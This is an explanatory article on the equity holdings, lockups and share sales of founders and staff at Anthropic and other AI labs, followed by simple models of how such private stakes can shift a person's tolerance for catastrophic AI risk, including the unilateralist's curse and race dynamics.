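# Equity stakes and personal financial incentives of AI lab founders and staff

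## How are founders and staff paid, and how much do they stand to gain?

Equity is ownership of part of a company, held as shares or as rights to receive or buy shares. The companies that build the most capable AI systems pay their founders and much of their staff in equity, which has made thousands of people rich as those companies have grown. Many of the same people think that a sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They also decide, or help decide, whether to train such a system, release it, or keep scaling it up despite a known risk.

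The people who judge whether a dangerous system is worth building may gain a great deal from building it. They would get much of the fortune if things go well, but the harm would fall on everyone if things go very badly, including billions of people who never held a share. This is a conflict of interest, in which a personal interest could distort a judgment that someone makes on behalf of others. A stake might change how much risk a person will run, what she sincerely believes about the risk, or only what she will say aloud, and it might do none of these. It is hard to assess these possibilities without first knowing what people hold, when they can sell it, and how much its value depends on AI.

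Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest lab to examine. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A company that lists its shares must publish a prospectus, and Anthropic's gives figures that, for a private company, outsiders can only piece together from leaks.

### What the founders own

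Founders get their shares when the company is worth next to nothing, so nearly all of the later value is gain. Co-founders often end up with very unequal amounts, but Anthropic's hold similar stakes. Seven people left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to start the company in January 2021. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes their holdings from the filing. On 30 September 2026, these ranged from Sam McCandlish's 231.8 million shares to Tom Brown's 244.2 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the sixth-largest holding, with 240.6 million, just behind his sister Daniela, the company's president. Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah each had about 242 million. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder too, does not appear in the ownership table, and the filing does not disclose his stake.

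Each of the seven therefore has about 1.4% of the company on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts all the shares there would be if everyone with a right to shares took them up. Lichtenberg estimates that total at 16.9 billion before the offering. Fewer shares actually exist, about 13.4 billion after the offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The difference largely explains why press reports in the same week valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and at $1.1 trillion, both of which are defensible.

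Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. At that price, 240 million shares are worth $19.9 billion, the figure Fore (2026) gives for each founder in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each took a salary of $654,167 in 2025, and that a raise in July 2026 brought it to $1.4 million. A one-cent rise in the share price adds $2.4 million to a holding of 240 million shares, which is more than a year's salary even after the raise, so a decision affects a founder's finances almost entirely through the share price.

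The founders' control of Anthropic does not depend on how much of it they own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, which the seven founders hold through a joint company. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to any money. (A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects the majority of the board.) The founders could sell their ordinary shares, or give most of them away as they have pledged, and keep those votes. This unusual arrangement separates voting power from financial interest, which people tend to conflate when they talk about a founder's "stake".

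### Options, stock units and vesting

Most staff join after a company's shares already have some value, and companies pay them differently from founders. The classic form is the stock option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) found in Anthropic's registration forms that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91. An employee who uses an option at that price pays $2.91 for a share that investors bought for $83 in the offering, a gain of $80.09. If the shares had been worth less than $2.91, the employee would have left the option unused and lost nothing.

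American tax law penalises options whose exercise price is below the share's value when they are granted, so companies normally get an appraisal and set the exercise price at the appraised value. An average of $2.91 therefore suggests that staff received many of their options when Anthropic was a far smaller company. At such a low exercise price, an option behaves almost exactly like a share.

Gains on newer options are more sensitive to the share price than gains on older ones. Suppose an engineer joined in the summer of 2026 and received options with an exercise price of $58.90, the price per share that investors paid in that spring's private funding round, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split. At a share price of $83, she gains $24.10 per option. If the share price rises 17%, to $97.17, her gain rises 59%, to $38.27, while the gain of a colleague with older options at $2.91 rises about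 18%. If the share price drops to $55, she would gain nothing by exercising her options that day, while her colleague would still gain $52.09 on each of his. Her gain per option is much smaller than his and changes by a larger percentage when the share price moves, but it cannot fall below zero.

The other common form is the restricted stock unit, or RSU, a promise to hand over one share once the holder has met certain conditions. The holder pays nothing for the share, so an RSU is worth the full share price and keeps some value as long as the share does. By Cameron's count, Anthropic's employees held over 1.1 billion RSUs and other non-option awards.

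Equity awards nearly always require the recipient to stay at the company. Vesting is the schedule by which the recipient comes to own the promised equity. Gerut reports that Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units (RSUs) in February 2026, and another 537,000 RSUs in July. The RSUs pay out only once the company is public, and then in quarterly instalments over several years for as long as the holder still works there. At $83 a share, the RSUs from those two grants are worth about $244 million for each sibling.

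Each of the founders would forfeit a lot of unvested equity by resigning, but it equals only a little over 1% of what each already owns. Vesting therefore gives a founder very little reason to stay. Someone who joined last year may have a much stronger reason, even if the contract terms are the same, because she could lose everything she has been promised.

The Amodeis' pay also shows that official figures can be a poor guide to what founders stand to gain. In the filing, Anthropic valued the stock and options that each sibling received for 2025 at about $13 million. Gerut calculates that the same awards would be worth about $330 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion, a level it briefly passed on its first day of trading. Accounting rules require a company to value equity on the day it grants it, so the reported figure doesn't change when the share price later rises.

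Many technology companies add a vesting cliff, an initial period during which no equity vests. Typically, a grant vests over four years with a one-year cliff, so an employee who leaves before twelve months gets nothing, and a quarter of the grant vests at the twelve-month mark. OpenAI had already cut its cliff from twelve months to six, and in December 2025 it dropped the cliff altogether, so that new hires began to earn equity from the start. The company was competing hard for researchers at the time, and the change made joining more attractive. It also meant that a new employee who fell out with her managers and left in her fifth month would keep the equity she had already earned instead of losing the entire grant.

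### What the average hides

At the offer price, 1.8 billion options with a gain of $80.09 each come to about $144 billion, and 1.1 billion other awards at $83 each come to about $91 billion. The total is roughly $235 billion, or a mean of about $44 million for each of the around 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. Fore gives a total of $232 billion and the same mean; the difference is due to rounding.

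The sum depends on the share price, and the price moved a great deal in a few days. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. By 24 November they had closed at $81.91, below the offer price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Here is the same calculation at each price, with the spring funding round for comparison:

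| Price per share | When | All staff options and awards | Mean per current employee | One founder's 240 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 | Private round, spring 2026 | $166 billion | $31 million | $14.1 billion |
| $83.00 | Offer price | $235 billion | $44 million | $19.9 billion |
| $111.50 | First trade, 19 November | $318 billion | $60 million | $26.8 billion |
| $97.17 | First day's close | $277 billion | $52 million | $23.3 billion |
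| $81.91 | Close, 24 November | $232 billion | $44 million | $19.7 billion |

Each founder lost about $7 billion on paper between the first trade and the close five days later. Technology shares were falling generally, and no one reported that the founders had done anything to cause the loss.

The listing did not create most of the wealth in the first row of the table. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, puts the combined holdings of employees and founders at roughly $433 billion at the first day's close, under a headline about staff gaining some $430 billion "overnight". But they had held nearly all of these shares and options for months or years, and the rise since the spring round was about $175 billion, founders included. The financial incentive therefore predates the listing. Employees and founders already had very large fortunes at stake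 when they made the decisions of 2025 and early 2026, and the listing mainly allowed them to begin selling.

A mean of $44 million also poorly describes what a typical employee has. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) notes that Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. More than four fifths of the present staff therefore joined in the following 21 months, when shares were already far more expensive and a grant of a given dollar value bought far fewer of them. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees (96%) hold more than $1 million and up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the workforce, the median employee has something like $10 million. The mean is more than four times as high because the largest holdings pull it up.

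The number of non-founder employees with at least $100 million is uncertain. Hill puts it at 598, a figure that Reuters cited, Fore took from Reuters, and many other reports rounded to 600. Fore's article on the day of the listing gives CNBC's figure of "at least 400" early hires above the same mark. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, since 598 is at least 400. Both are estimates from models, because the company has not published what individual employees hold. The count also changes with the share price, because a $100 million stake takes 1.2 million shares at $83 but only about 900,000 at the price of the first trade. A reader who needs one number can safely say "several hundred".

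The estimate per employee could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Some of the equity belongs to people who have left Anthropic. Cameron writes of "current and former employees", and if leavers hold part of the $235 billion, dividing all of it among present staff gives too high an answer. The total also includes unvested awards, which their holders could still lose. However, it leaves out shares that employees already own outright because they used their options earlier. The total can be roughly checked against the prospectus, which allowed directors, officers, staff, former staff and consultants other than the founders to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that this release was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up securities, so the group must hold a little over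 3.1 billion. That is perhaps 250 million more than the 2.9 billion options and awards in the calculation above, so the total looks about right, though the number of people to divide it by is less certain.

### When the paper turns into money

Founders and staff lose this wealth if the company fails before they sell their equity. We can therefore tell from the dates on which they may sell how long their financial interests stay tied to Anthropic's, and for how much of their wealth.

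A listing usually comes with a lockup, a period during which insiders may not sell most of their shares. It protects new investors from a flood of selling in the first weeks. Traditionally it lasts for about six months and ends all at once. Anthropic chose a staggered release, and MarketWatch sets out the schedule from the prospectus:

| Date | Who or what | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Non-founder staff, former staff, directors, officers and consultants | 315 million shares |
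| 15 December 2026 | Other locked-up shares | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Other locked-up shares | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Other locked-up shares | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Other locked-up shares | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Includes another 35% of staff holdings | 1.7 billion |

The remaining shares are then released from lockup in stages, after each earnings report, over about a year. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that people could still acquire through options, RSUs and convertible notes.

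The first and last entries matter most for ordinary employees. Fore reports that they could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% once the 2026 results are out. If everyone had sold the full 10%, the shares would have fetched about $26 billion at the offer price. MarketWatch points out that 857 million shares changed hands that day and that there is no way to tell, at least for now, how many of them came from staff. An employee who sells as much as she can at both dates will still have more than half of her equity in the company in the spring of 2027.

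A schedule of this sort makes the share price matter more on certain days. Someone who plans to sell a third of her holding just after the annual results has a strong interest in that week's price, and so in any news that comes out in the weeks before. One remedy is a preset trading plan, in which the employee fixes the dates and amounts of her sales well in advance, so that what she later learns at work cannot change them. American lawyers call these 10b5-1 plans, after the rule that allows them. Anthropic considered requiring rank-and-file staff to sell through such plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, which cites The Information.

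The founders were not part of the first-day release for staff, but they could sell in the offering itself. Each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million. At $74, the middle of the $70 to $78 range at which Anthropic had marketed the shares on 10 November, the same shares would have brought in almost exactly $250 million. It seems that the founders chose that amount and calculated the number of shares from it, and that strong demand then brought each of them another $30 million. Novaknown points out that the founders' price was set before the public could trade, and that anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 27% by 24 November.

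Each founder sold 3.4 million shares, about 1.4% of a holding of roughly 240 million. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each has between 237 million and 241 million shares after the sale. MarketWatch's account of the lockup gives no separate date for the founders' remaining shares, only the staged schedule that ends with all shares free to trade. Nearly all of the founders' wealth therefore still rises and falls with Anthropic. But the sale brought each of them $280 million before tax, which is already enough for any life one could reasonably want, so they no longer need the company to succeed in order to be rich.

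### Selling before there is a market

AI lab staff have mostly held equity in private companies, whose shares don't trade on an exchange. An employee can have shares worth $20 million on paper and still have trouble buying a house. Companies usually address this through a tender offer, which lets staff sell some of their shares to investors or to the company at a set price during a set period. The company decides whether to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

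For years OpenAI gave its staff "profit participation units", rights to a portion of future profits, instead of ordinary shares. This suited a business controlled by a charity. In October 2025 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of equity to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. It was the largest such sale on record for an AI company, with more than 600 sellers. The company capped each person's sales at $30 million, and about 75 people reached the cap.

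The average seller received about $11 million. The 75 or so who sold the maximum received about $2.25 billion in total, so roughly an eighth of the sellers collected a third of the money. The rest averaged a little over $8 million. The cap hides how unequal the sellers' holdings were, since a person who sold $30 million of shares may have had ten times as much left. OpenAI employed several thousand people by then, and most of them sold nothing in that round, because they had joined too recently, did not have enough vested equity, or preferred to keep their shares.

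In August 2026 OpenAI arranged a second large share sale, of about $7 billion, this time as a buyback, in which the company buys the shares with its own cash. The result is much the same for employees who sell, since they exchange equity for money either way, but it differs for the company and its remaining shareholders. When investors buy the shares, they take over the risk and the company's cash balance doesn't change. In a buyback, the company spends money it could have used for computing power or research, and each remaining shareholder owns a slightly larger percentage of a company with less cash.

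Sales like these make a person's wealth depend less on the company's success. They also give the company some influence over its staff, because it decides who may sell and when. Not everyone is eager to sell, though. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. Leaders' stakes vary between companies and within them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a very large holding, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, has no direct stake.

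### How closely the money follows AI

The value of Anthropic and OpenAI shares depends almost entirely on AI, because both companies sell access to their models and have no other sizable business. The shares gain value if demand for AI grows, but little else would support their price if a government halted the training of larger models or a serious accident drove customers away.

Founders and staff who hold shares in two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, are in much the same position as those at Anthropic, with most of their wealth in a single company that has a single line of business, though the sums are far smaller. Zhipu makes the GLM series of models, and MiniMax makes models for text, speech and video. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and MiniMax's shares roughly doubled on their first day. Hong Kong's rules are stricter than American practice on sales by controlling shareholders,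 who may not sell any shares in the first six months after a listing and may not sell enough to give up control in the following six.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, on terms that valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined business at $1.25 trillion. People who had held a stake only in AI now own part of a company that also launches satellites and sells internet access. At the merger price, AI made up about a fifth of the company's value. A researcher on the Grok models, xAI's main product, could therefore become richer in a year when the models did badly, if the rocket business did well. SpaceX listed in June 2026 with its own staggered lockup. Reuters reports that the first release, in August, more than doubled the number of shares on the market, and that 12.9 billion more will follow by mid-2027.

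In the months before its listing, SpaceX awarded Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two grants, according to Gerut. He receives them only if the company reaches certain market values and also meets a further goal, which is a human colony on Mars for one grant and data centres in space for the other. If he achieves all of this, the shares could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. Ordinary founder shares reward whatever makes the company more valuable, which might in principle include caution. The data-centre grant pays out only if the data centres are built, so Musk would get nothing from it if SpaceX had good reasons not to build them and decided against it.

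The link between pay and the success of AI is weaker at the older technology giants. In 2025 Meta set out to hire a new team of AI researchers. Altman said that June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and press reports described a package of about $250 million over four years for a researcher in his twenties. These sums are on the scale of an early Anthropic employee's fortune. But Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so its share price depends only partly on AI, through better ad targeting and investors' opinion of its AI spending. Any cash paid up front does not depend on the future of AI at all. Researchers who accept such offers therefore have rather little riding on which company wins the AI race.

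Google DeepMind pays its staff partly in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet makes most of its money from search and other advertising and also has a large cloud computing business, so no single model release is likely to double or halve its value. Its shares have been publicly traded for more than twenty years. A DeepMind researcher can normally sell her shares soon after they vest, subject to the company's insider trading rules, and invest the money elsewhere, so keeping most of her savings in Alphabet is her choice. By contrast, an Anthropic employee in November 2026 could not sell nine tenths of her holding.

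DeepMind researchers who own Alphabet shares also indirectly own a small part of Anthropic, one of their laboratory's main rivals, because Google was an early investor in the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the combined stakes of Google and Amazon in Anthropic at about $316 billion, more than twice what its seven founders have between them.

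## How does a private stake change the level of risk at which proceeding pays?

Two people can agree on how dangerous a new AI model is but disagree about whether to build it, because one tolerates more risk. A person's threshold for proceeding is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. Someone with a threshold of 10% would go ahead at a risk of 8% but not at 12%. A large shareholding can raise that threshold, lower it or leave it unchanged, and simple algebra is enough to work out which.

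The numbers in the worked examples below only illustrate how one quantity depends on another. They are not estimates of the real risk or predictions of what any actual founder would do.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that proceeding ends in catastrophe. If things go well, the decision-maker gains b and the rest of the world gains S. If they go badly, she loses l and the rest of the world suffers harm H. She counts all of these relative to stopping, so a fortune that would evaporate if her company halted development is part of b. The last quantity, a, is the weight she puts on the common good, and it is zero for someone who cares only about herself. Her expected gain from proceeding is (1 − p)(b + aS) and her expected loss is p(l + aH). The gain is larger when

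p < (b + aS) / (b + aS + l + aH)

A person with no private stake has b = l = 0, so the weight a cancels and her threshold is S / (S + H), which is also the best threshold for society.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of total gain to total loss. A private stake moves that ratio away from S/H, the world's gains divided by its losses, and towards b/l, her own gains divided by her own losses. It therefore raises the threshold only when b/l is greater than S/H. If her gains and losses are in the same proportion as the world's, her stake doesn't change the threshold, however large it is.

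Say the world gains 1 if the system works and loses 9 if it fails. Proceeding then benefits society only if the risk of failure is below 10%. Now suppose the decision-maker also has a private gain of 1, a private loss of 1 and a weight of 1 on the common good. Her threshold is 2/12, or 16.7%. It is higher because she has as much to gain as to lose, while the world has nine times as much to lose as to gain. If her private loss were 9, her threshold would fall back to 10%. If it were 20, her threshold would be 6.5%, which is more cautious than society would want.

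The weight on the common good matters a great deal, as the same example shows with a varied:

| Weight on the common good (a) | Threshold with b = l = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 36.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

Since b and S are both 1, a person with a weight of 1 cares as much about her own fortune as about all the good the system would do for everyone else. By contrast, an impartial person would consider $44 million, the mean holding of an Anthropic employee at the offer price, negligible compared with a cure for a common disease, and her threshold would barely move. A stake has a large effect only on people who care far more about themselves than about strangers, as nearly everyone does to some degree.

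Some AI leaders have given their own figures for p. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". At a threshold of 10%, that whole range is a reason to stop. At 16.7%, a little under half of it is compatible with going on. The comparison is loose, because Amodei was talking about how AI turns out overall and a decision about one model carries only part of that risk. It does suggest that the figures people in the industry quote are in the region where a few points on the threshold could change the answer. (A stake might also lead someone to underestimate p. That would change her estimate and leave her threshold where it was.)

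### One willing developer is enough

Several companies can build very capable systems, and if any of them proceeds, the result affects everyone. The risk threshold that matters is therefore the highest among these companies, not the average.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) studies the general form of this situation, in which any of several actors can take a step alone and each forms her own estimate of its net benefit. Some estimates are too high and others too low. The actor with the highest estimate acts, so the group takes harmful steps more often than it would if it pooled its judgment. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overrated the prize. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" and had a dozen or two shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could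 have done the same but hadn't.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that every actor wants what is best for all and that their errors are random. With five such actors, and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, there is about an even chance that someone will take a step whose true value is −1. The paper mentions self-interest only in a note, as a separate way for the decision to go wrong. Its model therefore gives a baseline to which one can add a private stake and see what changes.

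In a simple example, five AI developers are considering the same kind of system, which has a true risk of catastrophe of 20%. Each estimates the risk independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and proceeds only if its estimate is below a threshold of 10%. A developer's estimate must therefore be at least two standard deviations too low for it to proceed, which happens 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five proceeds is about 11%. If a private stake raises one developer's threshold to 17%, roughly as in the earlier example, and the other four stay at 10%, that developer proceeds 27% of the time and the chance that at least one proceeds rises to about 34%. If all five had a threshold of 17%, that chance would be 80%.

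These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, but real developers read the same papers and run many of the same tests. If all five made exactly the same error, the curse would disappear. Five developers with a threshold of 10% would behave like one, and someone would proceed only 2.3% of the time. If a stake raised one developer's threshold to 17%, someone would proceed 27% of the time. A stake therefore makes it more likely that someone proceeds even without the curse, and by a larger factor than with it.

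A standard reply is that rational actors would allow for the curse, as experienced bidders do when they bid below their own valuation. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in principle. A developer should reason that her decision makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, in which case the others have probably all reached lower estimates than hers. She should therefore require a higher estimate before acting, and the more developers there are, the higher it should be. In their model, a lone actor needs an estimated value above zero, but the best cut-off rises to 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

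If the five developers in the example all had the same aims, they could bring the group's error rate back to 2.3% by each lowering its threshold from 10% to 7%. If four of them do this and the fifth stays at 17%, someone still proceeds about 29% of the time, compared with 34% before, so the caution of the four makes little difference. The fifth may be rational too and make the same three-point allowance for its own optimism. It would then proceed on any estimate below 14%, and the chance that someone proceeds would be 13%. Reasoning well about other people's evidence corrects a developer's estimate, but it gives the developer no reason to want a different trade-off between its own gains and the world's losses.

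Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason this well in practice, and they propose that actors defer to the group, for instance by holding a majority vote among those able to act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove most of the problem. A vote limits the effect of one unusual stake. If four developers have thresholds of 10% and one has a threshold of 17%, a majority of the five would approve the system less than once in a thousand tries. But if they all share the stake and each has a threshold of 17%, a majority approves 13% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people who would suffer the consequences and anyone who decided long ago not to acquire the ability.

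They also discuss the objection that history seems full of stubborn individuals who were right. Under their proposal, perhaps Galileo should have deferred to the Church and Daniel Ellsberg should have kept the Pentagon Papers to himself. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) adds that society often copes with the curse without anyone thinking about it. A chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, since later stages of drug testing exist to catch her mistakes, and markets need entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think are bad. Armstrong believes the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. The curse also does no harm when the project is good. If the true risk were 5%, letting the most willing developer decide would be an advantage,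 and the danger would be that one overly pessimistic person could veto the project.

### Shareholders die too

One objection is that money shouldn't make shareholders any less careful, because an AI system that kills everyone would kill them too. Their shares would be worth nothing to them, and their private loss l would be as large as a private loss can be.

The answer depends on how much risk of death a person will accept for a given amount of money. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives an example in which a value of $10 million implies a willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. Rich people pay more, so an employee who had $2 million before her shares rose sharply in value might value her life at $12 million,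 or six times her wealth at that point.

The other ingredient is relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as wealth grows. When it equals 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $2 million to $4 million or from $2 billion to $4 billion. When it equals 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If being dead has a utility of zero and wealth, w, is measured in multiples of $2 million, the value of a statistical life determines the constant in each utility function. Utility is then 6 + ln(w) in the logarithmic case and 7 − 1/w when relative risk aversion is 2. Both equal 6 at the starting wealth of $2 million.

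If a gamble leads either to death or to $44 million, she should take it as long as the probability of survival times the utility of $44 million is more than 6. With logarithmic utility, $44 million gives 6 + ln(22), or 9.09, and 6 divided by 9.09 is 0.66. She accepts a risk of death of up to 34%. The same steps give the other entries here:

| What she has if she declines | What she has if she survives | Highest acceptable risk of death, logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
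|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $44 million | 34% | 14% |
| $10 million | $44 million | 16% | 2% |
| $44 million | $88 million | 7% | 0.3% |
| $20 billion | $40 billion | 4% | 0.0007% |

The objection is partly right. For someone who is already rich and whose money is safe, more wealth justifies only a small extra risk of death, and almost none with a relative risk aversion of 2. A founder with $20 billion would accept about one chance in 140,000 of dying to double it. But someone who has $2 million and could have $44 million may rationally accept a large risk, even if she values her life highly and knows that she would die along with everyone else.

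Which of these describes an actual employee depends on what would happen to her shares if the company stopped development. If the shares would become worthless, declining the gamble leaves an employee who has $44 million on paper with only $2 million. If she has been able to sell some of her shares and has $10 million in the bank, the risk she would accept falls from 34% to 16%, or from 14% to 2%. The date on which she may sell therefore affects how much risk she would accept, and an employee whose shares are still locked up would lose more from a pause than a colleague with the same wealth in a pension fund.

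*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies the same kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption, and considers an AI technology that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to use the technology for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if humanity survives and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With relative risk aversion of 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy is never to use the technology, even with logarithmic utility.

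Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing, and most economists who work on such questions assume a relative risk aversion above 1, which puts a ceiling on utility. In the employee's case, a relative risk aversion of 2 puts the ceiling at 7, so not even infinite wealth would justify a risk above one in seven. Jones gets a similar result for society, where infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 7%. He also concludes that rich people should be much less willing to gamble on AI than poor people, which is nearly the opposite of the popular picture of the reckless tech billionaire. If a billionaire does turn out to be reckless, a desire for more money to spend is a poor explanation.

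The prospect of longer life can justify more risk than the prospect of higher consumption because, as Jones points out, extra years of life do not lose their appeal in the way that extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk in his model with 10% growth and relative risk aversion of 2 would rise from about 5% to 29%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a superintelligent AI could develop medicine that extends this to about 1,400. If all that counts is the life expectancy of people now alive, launching it at once is better than never launching it as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. When waiting is also an option, he often recommends a delay of some years to make the system safer.

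A safety researcher with no equity, or a retired teacher, has the same reason as a shareholder to hope that AI will lengthen their life. In the formula, this prospect increases b for everyone and S as well, so it need not make a developer's interests differ from those of other living people. The interests of future generations do differ, because they have no years to gain from an early launch and their whole existence is part of H. That may be why a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity should. For anyone who expects AI to defeat ageing, money could easily be the smaller part of their private stake.

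All of these calculations use a value of life based on small, personal risks such as car accidents. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that it carries over to extinction. She estimates that a value of roughly $0.75 million per life would justify American spending on asteroid defence, which is a tenth of the benchmark Jones uses. Governments may underspend because other countries would share the benefit, or because the public finds tiny probabilities hard to grasp. Either way, people seem to pay much less to avoid a shared catastrophe than their spending on private safety would suggest. If developers do the same, they act as if l were smaller than it is.

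### Losses that stop at zero

Most catastrophes would not kill the shareholders. An AI system might help someone cause an epidemic or bring down a banking system, yet leave the people who built it physically unharmed. In such cases the financial side of l matters more, and it is limited. A share's value cannot fall below zero, and people the company has harmed generally cannot make its shareholders pay for damage the company cannot cover.

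If a company worth $1 trillion releases a system with a 10% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, including the loss of the company itself, its shareholders' expected loss is 10% of $1 trillion, or $100 billion. They gain on average if a successful release would add more than $111 billion to the company's value. If they had to bear all the damage, it would have to add more than $1.11 trillion. Customers would also benefit from a good system, which narrows the gap between the two figures for society, but a tenfold gap still leaves many cases in which shareholders would gain from a release that harms society on balance. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the usual models of risky investment also cap an investor's loss, at the money already spent, and argues that this leaves out most of what could go wrong with advanced AI.

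Equity resembles an option because its losses stop at zero. With actual stock options, losses stop sooner, when the share price falls to the exercise price. The engineer who joined Anthropic in the summer of 2026, for example, has options at $58.90. In a hypothetical case where the share price is $83, the company can play safe, which leaves the price unchanged, or take a risk that sends it to $120 or $40 with equal probability. The risk lowers the expected price to $80, so a shareholder loses $3 per share on average. But it raises the engineer's expected gain from $24.10 to $30.55 per option, because she has an even chance of gaining $61.10 or nothing. She benefits, on average, from a risk that makes the company less valuable. Her colleague with options at $2.91 loses an average of $3 per option, as a shareholder would, because his options would still be worth exercising at $40.

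The floor has less influence on people who are far above it. A founder with $20 billion in shares could lose all of it in a scandal that destroys the company, which ought to make her careful about accidents that customers and regulators would trace back to it. A large holding may well improve her judgment about such harms. But the share price doesn't reflect damage beyond what the company is worth, or damage that no one can trace to a particular company.

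### If a rival will build it anyway

The calculation so far has assumed that if a company stops, nobody else proceeds. Many people at AI companies believe that somebody else would, and this belief changes the calculation mainly for people with something to gain.

Suppose that a rival, who is exactly as safe, will proceed with probability q if the decision-maker holds back. If the rival proceeds and succeeds, the world still gets S, but she doesn't get b. If the rival fails, she and the world suffer the same losses as if she had done it herself. She can now affect the shared consequences only in the cases where the rival would have stopped. In the formula, S, l and H all shrink by the factor 1 − q, and b stays whole:

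p < (b + (1 − q)aS) / (b + (1 − q)(aS + l + aH))

With the same values as before, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival proceeds anyway (q) | Threshold with a private stake (a = b = l = 1) | Threshold with no private stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 10% |
| 90% | 52.4% | 10% |
| 100% | no limit | indifferent |

A person with no stake keeps a threshold of 10% as long as there is any chance that her restraint will matter. If there is none, she has no reason to choose either way. For a person with a stake, the rival makes the catastrophe seem increasingly likely to happen whatever she does, while her fortune still depends on her choice. A modest private gain that would have moved her threshold by a few percentage points without the rival can then remove the limit altogether.

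Tan derives the extreme case for two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Both suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so the loss is the same whether a competitor leads or follows, and it cancels when the competitor compares the two. The choice then depends only on the prize, the investment and the chance of success. Suppose the investment costs 1, the chance of a safe outcome is 80%, a catastrophe means a loss of 20 for each side, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 6.25, but going first is better than following once the prize passes 1.25. For any prize between those two numbers, each competitor deploys and expects to be worse off than if neither had. Tan calls this the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the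 region larger without deterring either competitor. The calculation differs in a nuclear standoff because a country that doesn't fire can expect to survive.

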